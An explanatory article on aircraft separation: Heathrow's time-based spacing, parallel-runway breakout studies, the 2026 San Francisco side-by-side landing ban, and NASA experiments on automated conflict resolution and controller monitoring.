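The approach controllers became slightly less aware of aircraft types and wake categories, because they watched the markers instead of the flight details. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter if the markers disappeared. Controllers would then have to decide whether the aircraft already on approach could safely continue, and go back to fixed distances for the rest. The wind can also change after a controller has set the gap. If a 25-knot headwind dropped to 5 knots, an aircraft 3.5 miles behind another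 would be only 79 seconds behind it instead of 90, and the wake would last longer. The following crew might not know the gap had become too short, and would depend on the controller to notice.

Heathrow's results have been good. NATS's *Enhanced time based separation scheduled for arrival early 2018* reports an average of 0.8 more landings an hour in all winds and 2.6 more in headwinds above 20 knots. Spacing-related go-arounds fell by 30% in the first year, and reported wake encounters below 6,000 feet also fell by 30%. A NATS presentation, *Time Based Separation Experience with World first implementation at London Heathrow* (2017), reports more cautiously that neither go-arounds nor wake reports increased, and that no wake report was associated with the new separations.

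The markers may not explain all of the improvement. A campaign to make pilots fly their assigned speeds raised compliance from 60% to about 80%, which would itself have kept gaps from closing. The wake figures also depend on pilots filing reports. Still, the presentation's data cover almost 200,000 pairs of arrivals in one year, and about 80% of those pairs were closer together than the old rules allowed. A large rise in dangerous encounters would probably have shown up. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, included time-based separations in its procedures in November 2024, according to NATS's *The history of Time Based Separation (TBS)* (2025).

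### Spacing held by the aircraft

In interval management, the controller assigns a crew a gap to keep behind a particular aircraft. Equipment on board receives that aircraft's broadcast position and calculates a speed that will keep the gap, and the pilots fly that speed. The controller normally remains responsible for separation.

This can reduce the extra room that controllers leave for error, though it does not change the minimum distance. Suppose the minimum is 90 seconds and the actual gaps vary around their target with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. To keep 19 of every 20 gaps above the minimum, a controller has to aim for about 106 seconds, or 34 landings an hour. If the equipment halves the variation, the target falls to 98 seconds and the rate rises to almost 37 an hour.

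NASA tested such equipment in 2017 with three aircraft flying in line over Washington state. It generally achieved the assigned spacing, but pilots found that it required too many speed changes. American Airlines later tried a version on its Airbus A321s, mainly to manage spacing well before the final approach. Trials like these cannot show how many more landings a busy runway could handle or how often crews would have to go around.

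If the aircraft ahead slows unexpectedly and the gap closes, the crew behind fly the lower speed that their equipment calculates. If they cannot fly it safely, or the equipment fails, they tell the controller, who goes back to assigning speeds and headings. Taking over is simple several miles from the runway but could be harder close to it, because the controller may have been paying less attention to a gap that the aircraft was managing.

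### Leaving the runway sooner

When the distances required to avoid wake turbulence shrink, the time each aircraft spends on the runway more often limits how closely arrivals can be spaced. Airports shorten that time with angled exits that aircraft can take at higher speed, and crews help by choosing an exit before they land. Some aircraft can adjust their braking automatically to reach the chosen exit.

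Since 2018, the Heathrow software has also predicted how much each gap will shrink as the aircraft slow down. NATS's *Heathrow implements world's first fully systemised Optimised Runway Delivery tool* explains that the software shows controllers the gap needed for the runway to clear when this is larger than the wake gap. ADS's *Enhanced TBS adds resilience to Heathrow operations* (2018) reports that the new version added about 1.4 landings an hour in its first four months. Heathrow adopted the finer European wake categories at the same time, so the figure does not show how much of the gain came from managing runway time better.

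International rules allow 2.5-mile spacing only where landing aircraft spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average. An aircraft at 140 knots on a three-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second and crosses the threshold at about 50 feet. If it is 2.5 miles, or 64 seconds, behind an aircraft that takes 50 seconds to leave the runway, it is at about 230 feet and 14 seconds from the threshold when the runway clears. If the leader misses its exit and takes 60 seconds, the follower is at about 100 feet and four seconds from the threshold.

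The crew of the following aircraft must go around if the runway is not clear in time. US controllers may clear an aircraft to land while another is still ahead of it, expecting the runway to be empty when it arrives, so a crew with a landing clearance may still find the runway occupied. In good visibility, the pilots can see an aircraft that is slow to leave the runway, and they have had the whole approach to prepare for a go-around. In fog they may not see it at all, which is one reason controllers leave larger gaps when visibility is poor.

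### When a go-around comes too late

A pilot who encounters a wake close to the ground has very little time to react. Wakes sink behind an aircraft, but near the ground they stop sinking and spread sideways. In still air or a light crosswind, one can linger over the runway. Morris and colleagues note that pilots report the most encounters in light winds, still air and tailwinds. A wake can roll an aircraft within a second or two, and an A320 banked at 30 degrees has one wingtip almost 30 feet lower than its fuselage. Adding thrust does not stop the roll, so the pilot has to level the wings before climbing away.

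In May 1972, a Delta Air Lines DC-9 on a training flight was landing near Fort Worth, Texas, a little under a minute behind a much larger DC-10. Close to the runway threshold, the DC-10's wake rolled the DC-9 until a wingtip struck the ground, and all four people on board died. Only a longer gap could have reliably saved them, because the pilots would have felt the roll immediately and quicker detection would hardly have helped.

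An occupied runway is dangerous if the arriving crew do not know about it. In February 2023, a controller at Austin, Texas, let a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 take off in fog ahead of a FedEx Boeing 767 that was about three miles from landing. The 737 took longer to depart than the controller expected, and he could not see either aircraft. The FedEx crew spotted the 737 just in time to go around, and the two aircraft came within 200 feet of each other.

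One night in February 1991, a controller at Los Angeles told the crew of a small SkyWest airliner to wait on the runway, then forgot about them and cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land there. The 737's first officer saw the other aircraft only after the main wheels had touched down, too late to avoid it. The collision and fire killed 35 people. The 737's crew had followed their clearance correctly, and only the controller was in a good position to prevent the accident.

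### A supervisor with no other job

Controllers still use the procedure that put the SkyWest aircraft on the runway, which they now call "line up and wait". An aircraft taxis into position before controllers can clear it for take-off, so it is ready to go as soon as the runway is free. On a runway that also handles arrivals, the time saved can let an aircraft depart in one gap between landings instead of waiting for the next.

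On 24 November 2026, the FAA began requiring towers that use the "line up and wait" procedure to have a supervisor or controller-in-charge who does no other job at the same time. The agency had previously only recommended this, but it changed "should" to "must" (Silverman, 2026, *New 'Line Up and Wait' FAA rule*). The controller responsible for the runway also cannot handle jobs such as directing aircraft on the taxiways.

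The rule reduces capacity somewhat. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Tightens Line Up And Wait Requirements*, notes that towers without enough staff will be unable to use the procedure, and that the FAA is already short of controllers. The FAA did not estimate the effect. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist quoted by Silverman, thought the procedure saved a few seconds per take-off and allowed a few extra departures an hour in good weather. Schlappig (2026), in *New FAA Rule For Planes Lining Up On Runways May Cause Delays*, quotes an airline pilot who expected delays.

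The rule fits Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that people miss failures mainly when other work competes for their attention. But a supervisor has to watch a whole tower for hours, usually without seeing anything go wrong, and still notice a forgotten aircraft early enough to warn the controller, who then has to radio the arriving crew while they can still go around. At 140 knots, they have 77 seconds to do all this before an aircraft three miles out crosses the threshold, and about 12 seconds if it is already down to 200 feet.

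## Simultaneous approaches to close parallel runways

Aircraft approaching a single runway one behind another usually close on each other slowly, but two descending side by side can have far less time to avoid a collision. If one flying at 150 knots turns 30 degrees towards the other, it moves sideways at 75 knots, and the other aircraft may be only half a mile away. The second crew may be flying correctly in cloud, with no reason to expect the turn.

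Airports accept the risk because a second arrival runway adds a lot of capacity. Crews can keep apart by eye in clear weather, but in cloud controllers have to merge the two streams of traffic into one unless they have a procedure for monitoring both. San Francisco International Airport (SFO) has parallel runways only 750 feet apart. An older page from SFO lists about 60 arrivals an hour in fair weather and about 30 when low visibility puts aircraft in single file.

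In 1987, the FAA began two programmes to recover some of the capacity that airports lose in cloud. The programmes led to a new kind of monitored approach and to experiments on how quickly a crew can get out of the way. *Evaluation of Boeing 747-400 Performance During ATC-Directed Breakouts on Final Approach* (Hollister, Rhoades and Lind, 1998) describes both.

### How controllers watch two approaches at once

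On a monitored approach, each runway has its own monitor controller, who watches a radar display and has no other traffic to handle. The display shows a no-transgression zone, a 2,000-foot-wide strip midway between the two approach paths, which no aircraft may enter. Until both aircraft have lined up with their runways, controllers keep them 1,000 feet apart vertically or three miles apart horizontally, because a pilot can easily overshoot the turn onto the approach.

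If an aircraft starts to drift, the monitor controller tells its crew to return to course. If it enters the zone or is about to, the controller orders a breakout for any aircraft it threatens. The plan has to work even if the straying crew never respond, since they may have tuned the wrong radio beam or lost control of the aircraft. Hollister and colleagues call any deviation that requires a controller to intervene a blunder. In a worst-case blunder, the aircraft continues into its neighbour's path.

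The monitor controller's order begins with the words "traffic alert", then gives a direction of turn, a heading, and an altitude to climb or descend to. The FAA's *ILS PRM RWY 28L*, a notice to pilots using one of San Francisco's monitored approaches, required two radios. Crews listen to the tower frequency on one and a monitor frequency on the other. The monitor controller speaks on both frequencies, so another pilot's transmission is less likely to block the warning.

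A breakout is harder for a crew than a go-around because they cannot load its path in advance and may have to descend if the other aircraft is above them.

Ordinary airport radar updates an aircraft's position about every five seconds, and in that time a blundering aircraft can move more than 600 feet sideways. The FAA developed the Precision Runway Monitor, which updates about once a second and warns the controller when an aircraft is heading for the zone. In 1991, the programme recommended allowing monitored approaches to two runways 3,400 to 4,300 feet apart. The FAA has since accepted 3,000 feet in some layouts.

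### Where the seconds go

At 150 knots, an aircraft covers 253 feet per second. If it turns 30 degrees towards the neighbouring approach, it closes on that approach at half that speed, about 127 feet per second. It then crosses a gap of 3,000 feet in 24 seconds, or 750 feet in 6 seconds.

That time has to cover the controller's decision, the radio message, the crew's response and the threatened aircraft's move out of the way. The table allows the controller three seconds after the aircraft enters the zone to decide on a breakout and start speaking, and the crew 8 or 17 seconds from the controller's first word to begin turning. Those were the average and maximum times that were tolerable in the FAA's risk analysis. The last two columns show how long the threatened aircraft then has to move aside before the other one reaches its path.

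| Runway spacing (feet) | Seconds to cross the whole gap | Seconds from entering the zone to the other path | Seconds left if the crew take 8 | Seconds left if the crew take 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 34 | 25 | 14 | 5 |
| 3,400 | 27 | 21 | 10 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 24 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 20 | 18 | 7 | −2 |
| 750 | 6 | No room for a zone | −5 | −14 |

In nine seconds, an aircraft turning at the standard three degrees per second moves about 500 feet sideways, and can also change height. A crew that takes 17 seconds to respond at 3,000-foot spacing has barely begun to turn when the other aircraft arrives.

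The table treats the 30-degree turn as instant. At the standard rate the turn takes ten seconds, which adds about five seconds to the time to cross the whole gap. At the four wider spacings, nearly all of that extra time passes before the turning aircraft enters the zone, so the last three columns barely change. The extra time helps the threatened crew only if the controller acts before the turning aircraft reaches the zone, which the warning software may make possible.

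Most blundering aircraft would miss their neighbours anyway. An aircraft flying at an angle makes less progress towards the runway, so one that starts level with its neighbour 3,000 feet away will cross about 800 feet behind it. To hit its neighbour, it would have to start about 800 feet ahead. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes the dangerous starting positions as a "kill zone". But a controller who waited to see whether the aircraft would miss would have no time left to act.

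A controller's breakout is still unworkable at 750 feet. There is no zone at that spacing, so the times in the table are measured from the start of the turn, and a gradual turn adds about five seconds. But a crew that took 8 seconds would begin its own turn at about the moment the other aircraft reached it.

The slowest crews largely determine how close together parallel runways can safely be. A 1973 estimate held that human delays mattered comparatively little. That would be a fair approximation if every crew responded in about the average time, because saving one second reduces the required spacing by only 127 feet. But the later experiments found response times that differed by ten seconds or more. In ten seconds, a blundering aircraft covers 1,270 feet, more than a third of the distance between runways 3,400 feet apart.

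### The breakout experiments

The FAA first measured breakouts in simulators of the Boeing 727 and the DC-10, older jets with few computers in the cockpit. Its analysts concluded that monitored approaches would be safe enough if crews knew more about them than existing training provided. Crews with that preparation began the turn an average of less than 8 seconds after the controller started speaking, and the slowest took less than 17.

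In later tests, crews of more automated aircraft had trouble with the avionics and responded more slowly. The FAA commissioned two studies to find out why, one on the Airbus A320 and one on the Boeing 747-400. In 1995, Hollister and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested airline pilots qualified on the 747-400 in a simulator of that aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center. They applied the same limits of 8 and 17 seconds.

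The pilots in the first phase had only their normal training and heard the controller's standard wording. In the second phase, crews watched a video about close parallel approaches and read an information page and a training bulletin, and the controller's order began with "traffic alert". The third phase used the same preparation and wording but tested only approaches on autopilot. Crews spent half of each session following a written procedure that kept the autopilot connected during the breakout, and the other half following one that required them to disconnect it and fly by hand.

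| Preparation | How the crew flew | Average time to start turning | Responses over 17 seconds | Met the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | Approach by hand | Under 8 seconds | Two trials | No |
| Normal training | Approach on autopilot | Over 8 seconds | 29% | No |
| Video, reading and new wording | Either | Similar to normal training | Similar to normal training | No |
| The same, plus a written procedure | Approach and breakout on autopilot | About 15 seconds | 21 of 76 | No |
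| The same, plus a written procedure | Approach on autopilot, breakout by hand | Under 8 seconds | None | Yes |

A specific instruction to disconnect the autopilot shortened pilots' response times. Explaining the danger had little effect on those times, although the pilots said the new wording was useful and all but one thought the written material made them more aware of the situation.

Hollister and colleagues saw no serious problem with breakouts from hand-flown approaches. They thought training crews to ignore the flight director during a breakout might have prevented the few slow responses, because its bars can keep pointing towards the runway. They also suggested discouraging turns below 400 feet. An airliner at that height is about half a minute from landing, so during that time the crew would mostly have to escape by climbing without turning.

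These results probably overstate how well real crews would perform. The pilots flew one breakout after another and expected more, whereas an airline pilot may never receive one in a whole career and would be surprised by it. The comparison between hand flying and autopilot use is more reliable than the times themselves, because the same crews used both procedures in the third phase.

### Why the autopilot is slower

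A pilot flying by hand can start to bank while the controller is still speaking. With the autopilot connected, the crew have to hear the heading, dial it into the panel and select a mode that follows it, then do the same for the altitude. If the autopilot has already locked on to the runway's radio beams, choosing a new heading may not release it. Some of the 737 pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested did not know how to leave the approach mode at that point.

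The FAA's *Aeronautical Information Manual*, its general guide for pilots, likewise encourages crews to use the autopilot on a monitored approach but tells them to disengage it for a breakout, because simulations showed that crews consistently start a breakout sooner when they fly it by hand.

The drawback of this advice is that many crews will have to switch suddenly from supervising the aircraft to turning it sharply near the ground, since the 747 pilots preferred to fly the approach on autopilot to reduce their workload. Long-haul pilots, who make the fewest landings, also flew less accurately by hand in the European tests. But turning promptly in the right direction matters much more in a breakout than precision does, and pilots in the experiments could do this.

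### Putting the warning in the cockpit

An alerting system on board the threatened aircraft could warn the crew directly, without waiting for a controller to notice the blunder and tell them what to do. This could save several seconds, but only if pilots follow its instructions.

Pritchett and Hansman, at MIT, ran a series of flight simulator experiments. In a preliminary evaluation, pilots departed from the commanded avoidance manoeuvre in more than 40% of cases, and they avoided collisions less successfully as a result. Some pilots responded late or flew a different manoeuvre from the one displayed, rather than refusing the command. Pilots sometimes do the same with TCAS commands.

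A second experiment helped explain why. Without automatic commands, people used different rules from the computer's to decide when they were in danger and which way to go. A pilot who checks an alert against the traffic display may therefore disagree with it, even when both judgments are based on the same information. Checking also takes time, and with runways 2,500 feet apart, a three-second delay uses up 380 feet of that separation.

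In the last experiment, Pritchett and Hansman displayed the rule that triggered the alert, such as the boundary that the other aircraft had to cross, and people reacted more consistently. This seems better than just telling pilots to obey the alert, because they can see the danger developing and understand the alert when it comes. But they still have to look at the display during a busy part of the flight.

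NASA obtained much quicker responses with a system designed for runways 2,500 feet apart. Each aircraft broadcast its position, and a cockpit computer alerted the crew if the neighbouring aircraft threatened their path. The crew then flew a climbing turn away from it. Terence Abbott and Dawn Elliott reported in 2001 that pilots in a 747-400 simulator took an average of 1.1 seconds to react, against a design goal of 2 seconds. The aircraft missed each other by an average of 2,236 feet, against a goal of 1,200.

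The reaction time can't be compared directly with the 8 seconds in the Lincoln Laboratory study, which included the time the controller spent speaking. The NASA crews also knew before the alert which way they would turn. This is the system's main advantage, because it leaves them almost nothing to work out. But the crews were also expecting blunders, and the average gives little indication of how slow the slowest crew was. The system protects no one if the straying aircraft stops broadcasting or broadcasts the wrong position.

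Savita Verma and colleagues at NASA later tested breakouts from simulated approaches to three parallel runways, with pilots flying some by hand and some on autopilot. A computer prepared the escape path for the crew. If the autopilot could follow such a path at the press of a button, it would lose much of its disadvantage, because the crew would not have to enter a heading and an altitude while another aircraft closed in.

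### San Francisco stops landing aircraft side by side

For decades, aircraft landed side by side at San Francisco in clear weather. One crew told the controller that they could see the aircraft next to them, and both aircraft continued together to runways 28 Left and 28 Right. The runways were too close together to fit a monitored zone between them, so the procedure relied on pilots watching each other.

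The FAA stopped simultaneous approaches to San Francisco International Airport's close parallel runways on 31 March 2026 and required controllers to stagger arrivals in all weather, with one aircraft behind the other. The airport was also starting six months of work that closed two other runways. Aviation Week (2026) reported that the maximum arrival rate fell from 54 an hour to 36, and that the closures and the ban each accounted for half of the drop. Average delays rose from five minutes to 20 (Maxwell, 2026, *FAA Announces New Landing Procedure to Speed Up Arrivals at SFO*).

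The FAA has explained the change only briefly. Its spokesman Ian Gregor said officials considered simultaneous landings on runways 750 feet apart too dangerous in such congested airspace, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *FAA launches new SFO landing procedure to speed up arrivals, reduce delays* (2026). He could not say why the agency had previously allowed them. In *FAA Prohibiting Side-by-side Clear-weather Approaches at KSFO Airport*, Thurber (2026) quotes a spokesman who attributed the change to a regular quarterly review and said it was unrelated to the risk assessments that followed the 2025 collision near Washington.

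Aviation Week reported that the review had found the procedure non-compliant, but the FAA declined to give details. A source familiar with the decision told the magazine that the concern was whether arriving aircraft could line up with their runways far enough out to stay safely apart. The source said no specific incident had prompted the decision.

That concern is reasonable, because a crew who overshoot the turn onto the approach can cross into the neighbouring path. In May 2021, a small Cirrus did this in clear weather at Centennial Airport near Denver, where the parallel runways are about 700 feet apart, and hit a twin-engined Metroliner lined up with the other runway. The Metroliner landed with a large hole in its fuselage, and the Cirrus came down under its emergency parachute. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB blamed the Cirrus pilot's overshoot and faulted the controller for not telling the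 Metroliner pilot about the Cirrus.

A crew already watching the other aircraft could respond faster than a monitor controller could reach them by radio. Six seconds, or about 11 if the other aircraft turns gradually, might be enough time for them to respond. But both pilots also have to slow their own aircraft, extend the flaps and landing gear, and watch the runway. The other aircraft may also be too far behind for them to see it from their seats.

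The best argument for the old procedure is that crews used it for decades at a busy airport without such a collision. However, even a very long record is weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event. If crews had flown a million side-by-side pairs without a collision, the true risk could still be as high as three collisions per million pairs at the usual 95% confidence level, about 17 times the recent worldwide rate of fatal accidents per flight. The FAA's decision therefore seems defensible, though without its analysis nobody outside the agency can judge how large it thought the risk was.

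### How staggered landings avoid the problem

On 12 August 2026, the FAA introduced what it called "staggered parallel landings" for clear weather. It had already required a stagger in March, so the change evidently let controllers stagger arrivals more closely. Maxwell reported that the FAA expected the arrival rate to rise from 36 an hour to 42. Barmann (2026) reported in *SFO Runway Repaving Now Set to Be Completed Early* that the rate had reached 45 on clear days by September.

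Staggering the aircraft on the two approaches gives pilots and controllers more time to react to a mistake. San Francisco has done this in poor weather since 2013, with 1.5 nautical miles between aircraft on the two approaches. If the leading aircraft turned 30 degrees across the other's path, it would cross well over a mile ahead, and if the following aircraft turned, it would cross a similar distance behind. The aircraft would miss each other even if nobody noticed the mistake for several seconds.

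The stagger brings back some of the danger from wake turbulence, though. When two aircraft fly exactly side by side, neither one's wake has time to reach the other. At 140 knots, an aircraft 1.5 miles behind reaches the same point 39 seconds after the leader. In that time, a crosswind of about 11 knots can carry the leader's wake 750 feet, onto the other approach path. The FAA's poor-weather procedure therefore restricts which sizes of aircraft can lead.

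San Francisco also has a monitored approach for days when the cloud is high enough for crews to see each other beneath it. One aircraft flies straight towards runway 28 Left while the other follows a slightly angled course towards 28 Right, which keeps them further apart in cloud. For the final visual segment, FAA's *LDA PRM RWY 28R*, the notice for the angled approach, required the crew to see both the other aircraft and the runway surroundings, expect to keep the other aircraft in sight, and have told the controller they could see it. A controller can order a breakout while the aircraft are still well apart, but near the runway safety again depends on the pilots seeing the other aircraft.

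Aviation Week reported that the March ban did not affect this approach or the poor-weather stagger. Crews can find it hard to tell the procedures apart. FAA's *Development of RNAV (GPS) PRM Approaches* warned crews not to confuse the two, and noted that a crew on an ordinary ILS approach might not know whether the controller was using the special stagger.

The FAA said in the spring that it did not plan to lift the ban when the runway work ended (Fox Business, *San Francisco airport expects major delays as FAA restricts some landings*). In August, Smits (2026) said in *FAA Eases, But Doesn't Lift, SFO's Parallel Landing Restrictions*, on an aviation enthusiasts' site, that a new monitored approach to runway 28 Right was a few weeks away, but the other coverage does not confirm this.

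The airport planned to return most departures to the reopened runways on 3 October. It expected to handle about 45 to 48 arrivals an hour in good weather and about 36 in low visibility, according to Airways' *San Francisco International Airport Plans October 3 Return to 1L/1R Departures*. Its old maximum was 54 an hour, which its spokesman said it had rarely reached.

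## Separating aircraft in flight by computer

Aircraft in cruise fly much farther apart than on San Francisco's parallel approaches, but about three times as fast. Each controller watches a block of airspace, called a sector, for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close if neither changes course. Software already warns of many conflicts, but the controller still decides which aircraft should turn, climb, descend or change speed, and tells the crew by radio or text message.

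*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008), a thesis based on experiments at NASA, gives the minimum separation between aircraft en route as five nautical miles horizontally, or 1,000 to 2,000 feet vertically depending on altitude. In 2005 the FAA counted 681 of the more serious breaches by controllers, who were then handling about 46 million flights a year, or roughly one such breach for every 68,000 flights.

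### How long five miles lasts

How much time the five-mile standard gives depends on how fast two aircraft are closing. In the table, the jets are at the same altitude on a collision course, and each flies at 450 knots except in the first row.

| Encounter | Closing speed (knots) | Time to cover five miles |
|---|---|---|
| One jet overtaking another 30 knots slower | 30 | 10 minutes |
| Paths crossing at 30 degrees | 233 | 77 seconds |
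| Paths crossing at 90 degrees | 636 | 28 seconds |
| Head-on | 900 | 20 seconds |

Controllers have to act well before the aircraft are five miles apart. If two jets are flying head-on and only one turns 20 degrees, it must turn while they are still 29 miles apart, almost two minutes before they would meet, for them to pass with five miles between them. If both turn 20 degrees to the right, they can wait until they are 15 miles apart, just under a minute before they would meet. Changing altitude can be quicker, since a jet descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses 1,000 feet in 30 seconds. These times don't include noticing the conflict, choosing a solution, sending the instruction or waiting for the crew to follow it.

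### Smaller minimums

Aviation authorities have fitted more aircraft into the same airspace by reducing the minimum distance between them. Above 29,000 feet, controllers used to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters that work by air pressure are less accurate in thin air. Better altimeters and autopilots allowed authorities to reduce this to 1,000 feet, over the North Atlantic from 1997 and in the United States in 2005. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, the change raised the number of usable levels from seven to 13. It also halved the time available to correct a mistake. An aircraft that leaves its level at 1,500 feet per minute now reaches the next one in 40 seconds instead of 80.

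Over the oceans, beyond radar range, crews used to report their positions by radio, often less than once every half hour. Controllers typically kept a gap of about ten minutes between aircraft on the same track and at the same altitude. Since 2019, satellites have picked up the positions that aircraft broadcast over the North Atlantic every few seconds, and controllers can let some suitably equipped aircraft follow each other as little as 14 miles apart.

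An aircraft flying 30 knots faster than the one ahead takes 28 minutes to close a 14-mile gap, which is long enough for a controller to send a text message and for the crew to answer it. Two aircraft meeting head-on would close the same gap in 56 seconds. The smaller oceanic minimums are therefore reasonable for aircraft flying in the same direction at similar speeds, and controllers put opposing traffic at different altitudes.

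Aircraft now follow the same track so precisely that one at the wrong altitude is likely to be directly in another's path. Older navigation equipment would probably have left it a mile or so to one side. Crews over the ocean may deliberately fly up to two miles to the right of their track to restore some of that scatter.

### Free flight

In 1995, a task force of RTCA, an American aviation advisory body, set out a more radical proposal called free flight, which would let crews choose their own routes and speeds. Controllers would step in only to prevent a conflict, protect a crowded area or keep aircraft out of closed airspace. In the fullest form of free flight, crews would also keep their own aircraft separated from others. Each aircraft would broadcast its position, and a cockpit computer would predict conflicts and suggest how to avoid them.

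Self-separation spreads the work, since every extra aircraft brings its own crew and computer. A cockpit computer failure affects one aircraft and its neighbours, whereas a ground computer failure can affect a whole region. But when two aircraft are on conflicting paths, their crews must choose compatible manoeuvres, and some aircraft will lack the equipment for years.

The controller's remaining role is harder to design. In simulations that mixed self-separating aircraft with ordinary ones, controllers' workload depended mainly on the aircraft they still managed, so the airspace could hold more traffic in total. But the controllers worried about relying too much on the automation and losing track of what the self-separating aircraft were doing. An experiment with 18 controllers gave some support to this concern. Those who only monitored free-flying traffic detected conflicts less well than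 those who actively controlled it, and denser traffic also made detection worse.

A controller who steps in only when something goes wrong also has to decide when to step in. Acting early adds work and may delay aircraft that would have resolved the conflict without help, but waiting means taking over a situation that is already getting worse. An automatic alert does not remove this difficulty, because someone still has to set its threshold, and any setting will be too early for some conflicts and too late for others.

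Free flight has been only partly adopted. In much of European airspace, airlines can now plan direct routes instead of following fixed airways, but controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### The Advanced Airspace Concept

Heinz Erzberger, a NASA engineer, proposed giving the job of separating aircraft to computers on the ground. In his Advanced Airspace Concept, published in 2001 and developed over the following years, a central computer finds conflicts, works out how to resolve them and sends new routes directly to each aircraft's flight management system. He wanted to raise the limit that controllers' workload places on traffic.

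Homola describes how the algorithm resolves a conflict:

1. It classifies the conflict, for example as two level aircraft or one level and one climbing, and ranks the possible manoeuvres for each aircraft.
2. It takes the first manoeuvre on the list and sketches a simple route.
3. It turns the sketch into a full flight path, allowing for the wind and the aircraft's performance. If the aircraft could not fly that path, it goes back and tries the next manoeuvre.
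4. It checks the path against other traffic. If the path leaves the conflict unresolved or creates a new one, it tries again, using the failure to guide the next attempt.

Prevot, Homola and colleagues (2011) tested a later version at NASA in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*. It has two layers. The first looks up to about 15 minutes ahead and changes whole routes if more than three minutes remain before the aircraft would lose separation. If less time remains, the second layer, a simpler program called TSAFE, calculates a change of heading for one or both aircraft. In the tests, the system sent this heading automatically with two minutes left, which is close to the limit for a head-on pair in which only one aircraft turns.

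Controllers would supervise the system, guide aircraft around storms, and handle any aircraft without a data link. The computer would refer a conflict to them only if the solution would cause a long delay or a large change of altitude or route. The air traffic service, which in this concept means the controllers and the computers together, would still be responsible for separation, and the crews' duties would hardly change.

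### People and algorithm at rising density

Homola compared human and automatic conflict resolution at the traffic levels of the time and at two and three times those levels. Nine participants, including retired controllers, worked through simulated half-hour runs. In the manual runs, they devised their own solutions with a route-planning tool. In the interactive runs, they could ask the algorithm for a solution and then accept, change or reject it. The algorithm also handled the same traffic by itself.

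The table shows the average number of times per run that two aircraft came closer than the standard allows.

| Traffic | Manual | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.5 |

At triple density, the manual runs had almost one violation a minute. Participants abandoned four of these runs, and one retired controller quit both attempts. Overload seems to explain most of the violations. The number of possible pairs of aircraft rises roughly with the square of the traffic, so going from double to triple density should slightly more than double the number of conflicts, but violations in the manual runs rose almost sixteenfold.

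The manual runs were also easier than real control in that a computer pointed out every predicted conflict and the participants' only job was to resolve them. People who also had to find the conflicts would probably have reached their limit at a lower density.

Neither the algorithm alone nor a person using it came close to an acceptable result at triple density. At double density, people using the algorithm did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but Homola ran the automatic condition only once per scenario and did not test the difference statistically. The results are good evidence that computer help becomes more valuable as traffic grows, but much weaker evidence on whether a person should approve each solution.

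### Three-hour shifts at twice the traffic

Prevot and colleagues tested the whole concept in two simulated control rooms in 2010. Over four afternoons, twelve controllers took turns working eight high-altitude sectors in the central United States, with thunderstorms on some routes and tight arrival schedules at nearby airports. Each session lasted three hours, because short trials tend to miss fatigue, boredom and the effects of changing shifts.

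Simulated traffic averaged about twice the real level at the time. The normal limit in those sectors was 18 aircraft at once, but the busiest sector in the simulation reached 62. Without intervention, the scenarios would have produced 1,450 losses of separation. Controllers and automation together prevented about 97% of them, and 42 occurred. Although that share is impressive, one loss of separation every 17 minutes across eight sectors is a poor safety record. In eight of the 42, the aircraft stayed at least 4.5 miles apart.

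Prevot and colleagues reviewed recordings of each event and allowed it more than one cause:

| Cause | Share of the 42 events |
|---|---|
| Computer detected the conflict late or not at all | 64% |
| New conflict after a last-minute TSAFE turn | 24% |
| Weakness in the computer's route planning | 19% |
| Controller error | 12% |
| Controller and computer issued clashing solutions | 12% |
| Mistake by someone playing a pilot | 5% |

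Most of the failures were therefore in the part of the job that the concept takes away from controllers. In 33 of the 42 events, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which makes its path harder to predict. A wider safety buffer would probably have prevented many of the milder events but caused more unnecessary turns. The TSAFE failures are more troubling because a turn that solved the immediate problem left the aircraft without a route to its destination, and a controller had to give it one before it came too close to another aircraft.

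Crowded sectors were no more prone to these events than quieter ones, and workload rose and fell more with storms and arrival schedules than with the number of aircraft. Controllers called the quiet periods "dull and boring" and the stormy ones "pretty intense". Nearly half of the events came in the last of the three hours, when about 25% of responses rated the operation "uncontrollable", compared with 16% earlier. Of the 42 events, 31% fell in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's one-hour turn. Those minutes make up 22% of the hour, so with so few events this is weak evidence that handovers caused them.

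When controllers said they wanted to do more themselves, nearly half asked to manually resolve short-term conflicts, which leave them the least time. The automation never failed completely in the simulation, so the results don't show how controllers would have coped with 62 aircraft without it.

### Catching what the computer misses

Other experiments have tested whether people notice when a conflict-detection system fails. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in simulated free flight. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had less mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without it. Parasuraman and others had found the same pattern in people monitoring a simulated cockpit, but this study is stronger evidence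 about air traffic control because the participants were professional controllers.

*Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) compared four kinds of automation. Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple simulator, according to *Less automation better for controllers* (Wood, 2009). One group saw altitudes in different colours. For the second, the computer highlighted possible collisions, for the third it also recommended solutions, and for the fourth it resolved the conflicts automatically.

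After the automation failed, the three groups with more automated help took significantly longer than the colour-coded group to detect an approaching collision. Sethumadhavan also froze the simulation at random moments and asked people to reconstruct the traffic from memory, and the colour-coded group did much better. Her dissertation, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, links the slower detection to poorer awareness of altitudes and destinations. The colours may have made altitudes easier to remember, so some of the colour-coded group's advantage could come from a better display rather than from having more to do.

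In a second scenario, the groups with more automation were again slower to detect a failure, although she had expected one failure to make people more careful. Warning people that the system can fail, or even having them experience a failure, may not be enough to keep them checking it.

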